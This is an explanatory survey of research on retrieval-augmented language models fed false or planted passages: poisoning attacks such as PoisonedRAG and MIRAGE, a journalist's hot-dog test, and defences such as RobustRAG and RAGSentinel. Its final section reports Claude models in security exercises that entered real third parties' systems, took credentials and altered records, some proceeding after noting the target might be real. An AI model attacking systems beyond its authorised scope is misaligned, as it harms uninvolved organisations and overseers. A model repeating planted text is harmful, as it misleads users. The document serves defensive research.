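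Retrieval made the answers slightly worse because it sometimes missed the relevant passage. Without any passages, the model correctly answered that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but when given three it replied that it had too little information. Fasolino then supplied three true passages on unrelated subjects, and the model declined to answer in all 147 runs.

Telling a model to use only the retrieved passages makes it easy for the model to abstain when they lack the answer. It doesn't protect against a plausible but wrong passage, because it also stops the model from checking the passage against what it learned in training.

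Amirshahi and colleagues tested larger models on 49 health questions, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Of these, 22 were about COVID-19 and 27 were about other treatments. The questions came from a research collection in which human assessors had judged web pages and news articles as helpful or harmful. The researchers gave each model one document at a time and checked whether its answer agreed with the medical evidence. They also used six types of false documents written by a language model.

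The table gives the percentage of correct answers to neutrally worded questions. The last row shows results for the type of false document that lowered accuracy the most overall.

| Document supplied | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful, written by people | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
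| False, written by a model | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

GPT-4.1 almost always followed the worst of the harmful model-written texts on general health. With harmful pages written by people, its score fell between the roughly 89% it would have had in every row if it had ignored the documents and the close to 0% it would have had with harmful ones if it had always followed them. Claude 3.5 Haiku and three open models showed the same pattern.

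These figures also make it possible to estimate how reliable retrieval has to be. Let h be the share of questions for which the one retrieved document is harmful, and assume that the rest get a helpful one. GPT-4.1's expected accuracy on general health is then

(1 − h) × 98.2% + h × 37.7%

If more than roughly 15% of the documents were harmful, the model's accuracy with retrieval would fall below the 88.9% it achieved without a document. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which scored only 70.4% without a document, the threshold is about 44%, because it had more to gain from a good one. Both estimates are rough because the scores without documents are based on only 27 questions.

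The wording of a question can mislead a model too. When the question presupposed the wrong answer, for example by attributing it to the user's doctor, GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health questions fell to 66.7% without a document. A helpful document raised it to 93.0%, a benefit that a model would lose if it ignored its documents.

### Why the COVID-19 answers held up better

Harmful documents misled both models much less on COVID-19 questions. GPT-5 still answered 80.2% of these questions correctly when given a harmful document, about six percentage points less than without one.

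A bad document changed the models' answers much more often on general health than on COVID-19. Prior accuracy does not explain the difference, because without documents GPT-4.1 did about equally well on both sets of questions and GPT-5 did only slightly better on COVID-19. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers had put more effort into training the models to resist misinformation about COVID-19. The models had probably also seen far more text on COVID-19 than on other subjects in the collection, such as using duct tape to remove warts.

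Differences between the documents may explain some of the gap. The COVID-19 documents came from news sites in the early months of the pandemic, while the general health ones came from a broad collection of web pages, so one set may have been more persuasive than the other.

### Adding a correct document

Supplying a helpful document alongside a false one restored some of the lost accuracy. Amirshahi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on general health questions whose wording leaned towards the right answer. With only the worst type of false text, it answered 1.7% correctly. Adding a helpful document raised this to 39.1% when the helpful document came first and 45.0% when it came second. With the same wording and no documents, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% correctly.

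The balance of helpful and false passages mattered more in sets of ten. GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly when eight passages were helpful and two were false. With eight false texts of the worst type and two helpful ones, it answered only 4.35% of the general health questions correctly, again with wording that leaned towards the truth.

In another test the researchers let ranking software choose the ten passages. About 94% of its choices for general health were false texts written by a model, and with neutral wording GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 13%. That result exaggerates the likely effect on a real search engine, because the researchers had put six such texts into the collection for every helpful document. These texts already made up about 77% of the collection before ranking increased their share.

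In the tests with one or two documents, the researchers gave the documents directly to the model. The results therefore show what a model does with a false document once it has one, but not how often such a document would get past the ranking and spam filters of a deployed product.

### Planted documents

A planted document is a false text that someone places in an index or on the web so that a model will retrieve and repeat it. It works only if the retriever ranks it among the top k passages for the question and the model then repeats its claim.

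Much of this research builds on PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024. They showed that a few crafted passages could steer a RAG system to an answer chosen by the attacker. The standard attack can plant several texts for each question, and researchers have since tested whether one is enough.

Chen and colleagues developed MIRAGE, an attack for an outsider who doesn't know the system's components or the questions people will ask. They tested it on biomedical literature, financial reports and news events, with 1,000 trials for each. In each trial, they planted one text in the index, asked a question they had not used to write it, and then removed the text. The retriever returned five passages, and in the main tests GPT-4o mini wrote the answers.

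The results depend on what the planted text is meant to change. In the easier condition, it targets a single fact. On the biomedical questions in this condition, the retriever returned the planted text in 75.7% of trials, and GPT-4o mini gave the false answer in 78.3%. The second figure appears to cover only trials in which the text was retrieved, because Chen and colleagues leave the rate undefined for attacks that were never retrieved. If so, multiplying the two gives an overall success rate of about 59%.

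In the harder condition, a single text has to change the answers to questions about any fact in a whole document. The retriever returned that text in 40.2% of biomedical trials, and the model gave the false answer in 46.8% of those, or about 19% of all biomedical trials.

Chen and colleagues also tested PoisonedRAG with only one planted text per question. When the text targeted a single biomedical fact and the retriever returned it, the model gave the false answer 56.3% of the time. So the older method was still fairly effective, though less so than MIRAGE.

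#### One planted text against several correct ones

In the main tests, the index held one correct document for each question. Chen and colleagues then added documents that gave the same answer in different words, up to a total of five. MIRAGE's success rate fell from 78.3% to 63.0% for a single targeted fact and from 46.8% to 37.6% for a whole document.

A model that picked at random between one planted passage and one correct one would give the false answer half the time. With one planted passage and four correct ones, it would do so 20% of the time. GPT-4o mini gave the false answer far more often, so the planted text had much more influence than its share of the evidence. The comparison is rough because the retriever may have missed some correct documents, which would have made the planted text a larger share of the prompt.

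The extra documents also made the retriever less likely to return the planted text, because six documents were now relevant and it returned only five. The overall success rate for a single fact therefore fell from 59% to at most 48%.

These results are hard to reconcile with those for the health questions, where two false passages had little effect when mixed with eight helpful ones, but the models and questions differed. GPT-4.1 could answer most of the health questions without any documents, while GPT-4o mini may have known much less about the specialised biomedical facts. Chen and colleagues had also used an automated process to make their planted texts persuasive. A majority of correct passages can apparently protect a model in some conditions, but neither study establishes how large that majority must be.

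#### Retrieving more passages

Another possible defence is to raise k so that genuine passages dilute the planted one. MIRAGE's results for single biomedical facts show why this may achieve little. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Passages retrieved | Planted text retrieved | False answer if retrieved | False answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58% |
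| 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 60% |

A longer list made each planted text less persuasive but also let more planted texts into the prompt, and the two effects almost exactly cancelled out.

A filter meant to remove planted texts before they reach the model can miss most of them. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to identify planted texts, it caught only 2.6% of the MIRAGE texts. These read like ordinary documents, so a filter that looks for strange wording or hidden commands is unlikely to catch them.

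### How close the tests come to real products

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested another attack that plants one text per question. They tried it on four open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of three public collections. The attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO.

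The indexes were much smaller than the full collections. Natural Questions has about 2.7 million documents, but the test index held 115 to 127 genuine passages. All 100 planted texts were in the same index and made up nearly half of it. On the open web, a planted text would compete with far more documents. The high success rates are better evidence of how small models treat a planted text than of how easily such a text would reach them.

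MIRAGE's tests were somewhat closer to a real product, with longer documents and stronger models. The attack also worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it worked almost as well when the system combined keyword search with vector search or used a second program to re-rank the results.

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with web search on two pages they had planted on their own imitation news site. One page was about a plane crash in Pennsylvania. Reuters had reported five injured passengers, but the planted page claimed that nobody on board was hurt and that two pedestrians were. GPT-5 noted the conflict but favoured the planted page because it cited official sources, which did not exist. GPT-5 also suggested that the differences might reflect early accounts that had since changed.

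That explanation would be reasonable for many real news stories, in which later reports do correct earlier ones. To check it, the model would have had to look for the official documents. The researchers had added the page's address to the search results, so the test did not show that GPT-5 could find the page on its own. Two chosen examples also cannot show how often GPT-5 would make such a mistake.

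### Changing passages after retrieval

An attacker who can alter a stored copy, or the software between the retriever and the model, can change a genuine passage after the system has selected it, without adding a new document to the index. Fasolino tested this with his Llama system by changing names or numbers in passages or adding a negation.

He measured the "fooled rate", the share of answers that were right with the original passages and no longer right after the change. It was 0.4% when none of the three passages had changed, 35.7% when one had, 54.0% when two had and 72.0% when all three had.

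The term is a little misleading, because the model often declined to answer instead of repeating the false information. When all three passages were altered, it declined in 62.9% of runs and used the altered information in 15.2%. Some runs count in both figures because the model quoted a false detail and then said it had too little information. Overall, changed names and changed numbers each appeared in about 15% of answers, while negations added to the passages appeared in only about 1%.

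The increase from one changed passage to three is less certain than it appears. Fasolino's software could change only passages that contained a suitable word or number, so the runs with three changes involved different questions from the runs with one. Also, only 105 runs had three changes, and the 95% confidence interval for their fooled rate is 51.5% to 92.0%. There is stronger evidence that even one changed passage can spoil an answer.

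### The hot-dog test

In February 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested whether one false web page could influence live AI products. He posted an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website and ranked himself first. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that he invented the contests, including a 2026 championship in South Dakota. He also invented some of his rivals, and the others were real journalists who had agreed to take part.

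Germain wrote the article in 20 minutes. Within a day, by his account, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini chatbot and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating his claim. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

In this test, unlike in the laboratory studies, the companies' own systems found and used the article after Germain published it. He did not give it to a model or add it to a set of search results. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, which introduces an interview with him, presents the experiment as a test of how an individual or a business could get these tools to spread lies.

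It was still one test on one subject, so it can't establish a success rate. It also doesn't show why Claude gave a different result. Claude may have used a different search index, ranked the page lower or given less weight to a claim someone makes about himself on his own website.

### Why subjects with few pages are most exposed

Germain chose a subject with almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data on searches for it is a flat line, which makes the subject easy to dominate. Search data doesn't measure how many pages cover a subject, but people have little reason to write about something that nobody looks up.

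A simple calculation shows how the number of genuine pages affects the risk. Suppose that n genuine pages answer a question, someone plants one false page, and all of them are equally likely to rank well. If the retriever returns five pages, the chance that the false page is among them is

5 / (n + 1)

or 100% when n is 4 or less.

| Genuine pages that answer the question | Chance of retrieving the false page | False page's share of the relevant results, if retrieved |
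|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 20% |
| 9 | 50% | 20% |
| 99 | 5% | 20% |

If there are no genuine pages on a subject, as was probably true of Germain's, the false page is certain to be retrieved and nothing contradicts it. The first few genuine pages contradict the false one, and further ones make it less likely to be retrieved at all. A false page written to match likely questions would be retrieved more often than if every page had an equal chance. MIRAGE's planted texts reached the top five results in at least 75.7% of trials when they targeted a single fact.

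Results from Lu and colleagues fit this pattern. Their index held just over one genuine passage per question for Natural Questions, two for HotpotQA and about 91 for MS-MARCO, and the attack's success fell in that order. This evidence is only suggestive, because the collections also contain different kinds of questions.

An obscure subject also weakens the other protections. A model has usually seen little about it in training, so it has little knowledge that would contradict a false page. Someone who asks about it probably does not know the answer either, and is less likely to notice a mistake. Voting among the retrieved documents cannot help if only one of them addresses the question.

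## Answering from each document separately and taking a vote

When a RAG system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, a single planted passage can sway the whole answer, as the MIRAGE tests showed. A possible defence is to have the model answer the question from each passage separately and then combine the answers. A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer based on it, which counts as one vote.

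Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced this defence as RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. For some questions, they proved that a limited number of false passages would not change a correct answer, whatever those passages contained.

### How RobustRAG combines the answers

RobustRAG works in four steps:

1. The retriever returns k passages (ten in the main tests).
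2. The model answers the question once for each passage. Its instructions are to reply "I don't know" if the passage has no relevant information.
3. Software discards the "I don't know" replies.
4. Software combines the remaining answers and keeps only what has enough support.

For multiple-choice questions, the last step is a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two ways of handling this.

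The keyword method extracts the important words from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It drops words with low counts, and the model answers the question again using only the remaining words. A word counts once per answer, however often the answer repeats it, so one planted passage can raise a count by at most one. If n passages produced an answer, a word survives when its count reaches

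min(α × n, β)

The default values for short answers are α = 0.2 and β = 3. With ten answers, a word has to appear in at least two of them to reach the final step. With five answers or fewer, one appearance is enough, so words from a single planted passage can reach that step.

The decoding method combines the passages while the model is writing. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Software adds these probabilities across the separate passages and chooses the token with the highest total. Each passage can add at most 1 to any total because a probability cannot exceed 1. For long answers, when the two highest totals are close, the method instead uses the token the model predicts without any passages.

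### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is easiest to see with a majority vote. If the leading answer among the genuine passages that remain after an attack is ahead of the runner-up by more votes than there are false passages, it wins even if every false passage supports the runner-up.

This holds whatever the false passages contain and wherever they rank, even against an attacker who knows the model, the question and the defence. But it assumes a limit on the number of false passages. RobustRAG runs after retrieval, so it cannot stop an attacker from filling the top ten results.

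Xiang and colleagues measured the defence by its certified accuracy, the share of test questions for which the answer is provably correct under any attack within a set limit. They tested 100 questions from each question-answering collection and set the limit at one false passage in ten. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, certified accuracy on questions about current events was 71% for multiple choice and, with the keyword method, 38% for short answers.

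The certified 38% is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack that plants one false passage, so attacks do not necessarily succeed on the other 62% of questions. When the researchers planted a PoisonedRAG text, the same system still answered 72% of questions correctly. It gave the attack's chosen false answer on 15%, compared with 80% for ordinary RAG. Because this test covered only one particular attack, accuracy under the worst possible attack with one false passage would be somewhere between 38% and 72% on these questions.

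Calculating the certificate requires the original genuine passages and the correct answer. Researchers have both for a test set, but users of a deployed system do not know which passages are genuine or what the correct answer is, so they cannot tell whether a particular answer is protected.

### Ten passages, then one

Suppose a retriever returns ten passages. Six support the right answer, one supports a wrong answer and three do not answer the question. An attacker then changes some of the six so that they support the same wrong answer.

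| Supporting passages corrupted | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the wrong answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Right |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Wrong |

In general, if r passages support the right answer and w support the wrong one, corrupting c of the supporting passages leaves r − c votes against w + c. The right answer wins if

c < (r − w) / 2

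which is 2.5 in this example. Corrupting a supporting passage does the most damage because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If the attacker changed the three passages that did not answer the question, the right answer would still win by six votes to four.

The vote can withstand one corrupted passage only if at least three passages are relevant, by the same 2f + 1 rule that applies to sensors. If only one passage is relevant, its answer wins whether or not it is true.

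The system then has three options. It can abstain unless at least two passages agree, which protects against a single planted passage but also rejects every true answer that appears on only one page, such as a village library's opening hours. It can search again with different wording, which helps only if another page exists and did not copy the first. Or it can decide whether to trust the source on other grounds, such as its past accuracy.

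### The cost in accuracy and time

With no attack, Mistral-7B correctly answered 69% of the short-answer questions about current events using ordinary RAG, 71% using the keyword method and 62% using the decoding method. The keyword method did more harm than the decoding method on longer answers. When Mistral-7B wrote short biographies, which another model scored out of 100, its average fell from 78.4 to 64.8 with the keyword method and to 71.2 with the decoding method.

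Engineers can recover some accuracy by giving the model several passages at a time. Using groups of three removed the decoding method's seven-point loss in accuracy. But ten passages make only four groups, and one false passage can make its whole group's answer wrong, so certified accuracy falls.

Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. RobustRAG uses ten prompts, but each is much shorter, so the time does not increase tenfold. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, measured a larger slowdown on their own equipment, from 0.49 to 3.15 seconds per question on one collection.

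A more basic problem is that some questions need facts from more than one passage. Suppose someone asks which country a bridge's designer was born in. One passage names the designer and another gives her birthplace. Neither passage answers the question alone, so the model replies "I don't know" for each one, which leaves no answers to count.

Quan and colleagues found that, when there was no attack, RobustRAG lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, a collection built around questions of this kind, from 73% to 57% with Mistral-7B and from 76% to 55% with Llama 3.1 8B. On MS-MARCO, a collection of ordinary search questions, accuracy with Mistral-7B rose from 82% to 87%.

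Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each. The system would first vote on who designed the bridge, then on where she was born. Each vote would need enough passages of its own, and if the first vote produced the wrong name, the second search would look up the wrong person.

### Weighting sources by their record

A plain vote gives a hospital's website and a spam blog equal weight. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, RA-RAG, that instead weights each source by its estimated accuracy. RA-RAG answers the question separately from each source's documents, discards answers that the documents don't support, and groups the rest by meaning. It then returns the answer from the group with the largest total weight.

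RA-RAG estimates the weights before anyone uses it, without human fact-checkers:

1. Every source starts with the same weight.
2. The system answers a set of test questions by weighted vote.
3. It calculates how often each source's answers agreed with the winning ones, ignoring questions on which the source had nothing relevant.
4. It turns these agreement rates into new weights and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle.

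If a source's agreement rate is a and there are N sources, its weight is

v = N × a − 1

In one of the researchers' examples, the question was when a television series returned for its eighth season. Of six sources, two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017 and three gave no answer. November 2018 would win a plain vote by two to one. But the two sources for it had estimated reliabilities of only 0.26 and 0.32, which gave them weights of 0.56 and 0.92, or 1.48 together. The source for November 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so RA-RAG gave the correct answer, November 2017.

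This method allows a system to act on a single good source, which a plain vote cannot do, but it depends entirely on the estimate of that source's reliability. Hwang and colleagues checked their estimates against fact-checked claims from two politicians and a news account on X, using Google News to find other coverage. They estimated that 17.5% and 53.9% of the politicians' claims were true, compared with actual shares of 16.5% and 60.6%. For the X account, they estimated 66.0%, and the actual share was 73.8%. The method was less accurate on individual X posts because few other outlets had yet covered such recent news.

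Asking all 1,000 sources in a simulation used about 627,000 tokens per question. RA-RAG can instead start with the most reliable source and stop once it has four relevant answers, which cut this to about 5,400 tokens. Accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

The researchers obtained these results with mostly simulated sources, and RA-RAG has no guarantee like RobustRAG's. In tests with nine sources, some of which gave false information 90% of the time, RA-RAG did well, while plain voting got much worse once there were more than four such sources. But RA-RAG starts estimating reliability by giving every source equal weight. If most sources repeated the same falsehoods on the test questions, they would win the early votes and RA-RAG would rate them as reliable.

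Hwang and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. Specialised subjects have few other sources to check against, and a source's good record can hide a sudden drop in its reliability. For example, if someone takes over a trusted account, its false posts keep the account's old weight until the next update.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests the simpler approach of multiplying each passage's similarity score by a reliability score for its source. A passage with a similarity of 0.96 from a source rated 0.5 would score 0.48 and rank below one with a similarity of 0.80 from a source rated 0.9, which would score 0.72. This changes which passages reach the model, but the model still reads them together, so one false passage from a highly rated source can sway the whole answer.

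### Filtering out passages that depart from the rest

Another approach removes suspicious passages and lets the model read the others together, which allows it to join facts across them. RAGSentinel, the defence that Quan and colleagues developed, looks for passages that push a neural network in a different direction from the majority:

1. An encoder, a network separate from the model that writes the answer, reads the question alone and then with each passage. Each reading produces a long list of numbers.
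2. Software subtracts the question-only list from each of the others. The difference, called a shift, represents what the passage added.
3. It drops the numbers that barely change, shortens unusually large shifts and subtracts the average shift, which mainly reflects the topic the passages share.
4. It finds the geometric median of the shifts, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Like an ordinary median, this point stays fairly close to the majority if fewer than half the shifts are false.
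5. It scores each passage by how far its shift departs from the median and from its nearest neighbours. The passages with the lowest scores, at most five out of ten, go into one prompt.

The table gives results for Mistral-7B when one of ten retrieved passages was a PoisonedRAG text. "Attack success" is the share of questions on which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer.

| Collection | Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Attack success |
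|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 71% | 53% | 40% |
| Natural Questions | RobustRAG | 64% | 69% | 11% |
| Natural Questions | RAGSentinel | 69% | 63% | 4% |
| HotpotQA | None | 73% | 38% | 60% |
| HotpotQA | RobustRAG | 57% | 57% | 30% |
| HotpotQA | RAGSentinel | 68% | 63% | 9% |
| MS-MARCO | None | 82% | 59% | 34% |
| MS-MARCO | RobustRAG | 87% | 87% | 3% |
| MS-MARCO | RAGSentinel | 82% | 77% | 5% |

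RAGSentinel's clearest advantage is on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine passages. It was also faster than RobustRAG, at about one second per question on Natural Questions. Each collection contributed only 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, and RobustRAG's apparent improvement under attack on Natural Questions is probably noise. Filtering can also lower accuracy when there is no attack. With Llama 3.1 8B, RAGSentinel reduced accuracy on HotpotQA from 76% to 61%.

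#### A guarantee with more conditions

Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel removes every planted passage if fewer than half the passages are planted, the shifts from genuine passages point in roughly the same direction, and the shifts from planted passages are far enough from all the genuine ones. RobustRAG's guarantee requires only a limit on the number of false passages, whereas this one also depends on how the encoder represents them. The researchers do not claim that every false text will meet the separation condition.

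Their measurements suggest that many do not. As the number of planted texts rose from one to four out of ten, average attack success rose from 6% to 36% and accuracy fell from 68% to 44%. Four out of ten is still a minority, so the filter would have removed all four texts if the other conditions had held.

One of the paper's worked examples also falls outside the guarantee, although the filter succeeded. Under the guarantee's conditions, every planted text would score further from the consensus than every genuine one. The example's question was at what age people can withdraw money from a US retirement account. The answer in two planted texts was 45, and RAGSentinel removed both. It also removed a genuine page of unanswered questions, which scored further from the consensus than one of the planted texts.

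The filter measures agreement rather than relevance. In another example, the question was which network broadcast a television episode, and the passage closest to the consensus described an educational video about teenage love. The model still answered correctly because other passages named the network. If only one passage had named it, the filter might have removed that passage for standing out from the rest.

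#### Attackers who know the defence

Xiang and colleagues warn that testing a defence against a weak attack can make it look safer than it is. Stronger attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, have defeated many methods that did well in earlier tests. A certified lower bound avoids this problem because it covers every attack within its limit.

Quan and colleagues tested RAGSentinel against three attacks designed with knowledge of its steps. For each question, the attacker wrote 50 false texts, ran them through a copy of the filter and planted the one most likely to get past one step. In one attack, the attacker chose the text closest to the consensus. In another, the attacker chose a text whose shift was just small enough that the filter would not shorten it, and in the third, a text whose shift was mostly in the numbers the filter drops.

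These attacks succeeded on 3% to 11% of questions, compared with 4% to 9% for the ordinary PoisonedRAG attack on Mistral-7B. The small increase is encouraging, especially since the attackers' copy used the same encoder as RAGSentinel's default. But the attackers planted only one text per question, chosen from a ready-made set. They could not query the defender's encoder and keep adjusting a text until it passed, and the researchers call that stronger attack an open problem.

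On MS-MARCO, the attacks in this test succeeded 3% to 4% of the time against RobustRAG and 7% to 11% of the time against RAGSentinel, so the figures do not support Quan and colleagues' claim that RAGSentinel performed best in every setting. However, the attackers chose their texts to get past RAGSentinel, so the results do not show how well RobustRAG would resist an attack designed against it.

### Judging whether the evidence is enough

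When voting and filtering leave too little evidence, the system should abstain, but language models often answer anyway. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. All the models it tested gave false answers to many questions for which the text was insufficient, and adding retrieved text made the models less likely to abstain.

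Telling a model to abstain only partly solves the problem. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested 12 models that were told to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. They still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. Some also refused up to 29.7% of the questions they could have answered. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to larger ones.

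Partly relevant passages are particularly likely to make a model guess. *CLADE* (2026) compares passages that name the answer, passages that name only the broader family it belongs to, and passages that do neither. If someone asks which species of bat lives in a cave and the passage mentions only horseshoe bats, the passage is accurate but does not answer the question. *CLADE* found that such passages can be enough to make a model guess when it would otherwise abstain. Documents may also answer only some parts of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests whether models can answer those parts and abstain on the others.

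Another option is to check the evidence before the model writes anything. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* argues for this because methods that judge the evidence from a finished answer did little better than chance on invented news stories, scoring between 0.503 and 0.520 where 0.5 is chance. The model could not have learned those stories in training, so the answer had to come from the documents.

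Developers can also train a model to judge for itself when to answer and when to abstain. *GRACE* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. If training examples with enough evidence to answer contained only the correct passage, and those without enough contained only irrelevant passages, the model could learn to tell them apart by superficial patterns. *GRACE* therefore mixes distracting passages into both kinds of example, and uses equal numbers of each kind so that the model does not learn to favour answering or abstaining.

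But *GRACE* creates its insufficient examples by removing the supporting passages. This prepares a model for missing evidence but not for false evidence.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests this difference with small models. The researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. The models should have abstained both when the evidence was missing and when it was altered. Instructions to abstain worked well in the first case but failed in the second.

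## Claude models told they had no internet access

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude language models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. In September Anthropic reported a fourth case, which it had missed in its first search.

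In the retrieval tests, an outsider usually supplied the false text, and the model often had little other information. Here the developer wrote the false statement and believed it. The models also had hours of other evidence from websites, servers and security certificates, but some of them interpreted almost all of it as consistent with the statement.

### The exercises

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the exercises as capture-the-flag challenges. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". It works as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results for hours without human involvement. Anthropic uses such exercises to assess a model's abilities before release, so it turns off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

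An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. The open connection resulted from a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed it. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

Across the four cases, the models entered third parties' systems and obtained credentials and private data. One model also altered user records. The cases consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

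The statement that the models had no internet access was easy to believe because security exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing company website doesn't show that the company exists. The statement also implied that anything that looked like the internet must be an imitation. A prompt that didn't mention internet access would have left open whether it was real or imitated.

### The same evidence, alone and in context

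Claude Mythos 5, the most capable of the released models involved, came close to recognising early in its run that it was on the real internet. It wrote in its reasoning that one website "smells like the REAL internet" and that its plan would be unacceptable if so. In the next step, it wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Its reasons included genuine security certificates from authorities it did not recognise and a system date in 2026, which can look wrong to a model trained on older data.

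Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) tests whether Mythos 5 could have read the evidence correctly. The researchers showed each result of the model's commands, without the rest of the run, to a separate instance of Mythos 5 and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. They then compared the answers with what the model had written during the run. They did the same for an unreleased research model of similar ability, using only results from the period when it was investigating whether the internet was real.

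| Reading of the evidence | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| Real, when shown alone | 79% | 66% |
| Real, during the run | 1% | 31% |
| Simulated, during the run | 72% | 38% |
| Ambiguous, during the run | – | 24% |
| No view given, during the run | 27% | 7% |

The separate instances had to answer the question, while the model in the run could ignore it, but this explains only part of the gap. Even when Mythos 5 took a side during the run, it called the evidence real in only about one in 70 cases.

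As with RobustRAG, reading each result separately keeps other text from influencing the answer. But the separate instances lacked useful context, so they might mistake a good simulation's result for a real one. Showing them results known to be simulated would have been a helpful control. If they had called most of those real too, the 79% would be weaker evidence of bias.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much evidence should be enough to overcome the prompt. Suppose that the prompt leaves only a 1% chance that the internet is real, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that each observation is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, and that the observations are independent. After n observations, Bayes' rule gives

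odds that the internet is real = 3ⁿ / 99

The probability is about 71% after five observations and over 98% after eight. But if the model assumes that a good simulation would also contain every observation, the factor is 1 instead of 3, and the probability stays at 1% however long the run lasts. This assumption is reasonable for an ordinary web page, which is easy to copy, but much less reasonable for a certificate signed by a genuine authority.

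The research model tried harder than Mythos 5 to find out whether it was on the real internet. Its target shut down after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. It then wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning and ran tests. Some evidence did point to a simulation, such as implausibly fast replies, and the model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet. When the researchers replayed this period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

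Mythos 5 never tested its environment systematically. The researchers paused its transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its harmful plan, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. By the 250th action it did so in about 15%, although it had seen more of the real internet by then. When the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read, acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27%.

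### A real company assumed to be in scope

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. The fictional company in its exercise had nearly the same name as a real one. After failing to find the flag on the practice system, the model found the real company's website. In its reasoning, the model described the site and its users as real, but it still treated the company as part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable from the exercise network.

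When the researchers paused the run and asked, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter the company's systems. Asked to identify the system it was attacking, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

The researchers next replayed parts of the run with new information added.

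| Information added | Only read pages or data | Went further | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Notice on the system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Information about permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none, since Opus 4.7 already accepted that it was. The model had almost no evidence about whether the company was in scope and rarely looked for any. In replays of key moments, its reasoning questioned who owned the system or whether the model had permission only 1.5% of the time.

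### Changing the evidence and running the model again

The researchers used the same method, called resampling, on Mythos 5. They cut the transcript at a chosen point, edited the text before it and let the model continue many times. In longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the results of Mythos 5's commands. A language model then graded whether Mythos 5 had taken the harmful action.

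One test began just before Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan. Clues that the internet was real, such as certificate details, raised the share of continuations in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%. From an earlier starting point, the model acted outside its test environment in roughly 74% to 89% of continuations, whether the clues suggested a real internet, a fake one or neither. In some continuations, the model noted that the environment might be real and said it was proceeding regardless.

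A single explicit line had a much larger effect. The researchers inserted a line into one result stating that the machine was live on the public internet, not an emulation or replica. After that, Mythos 5 never continued with its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.
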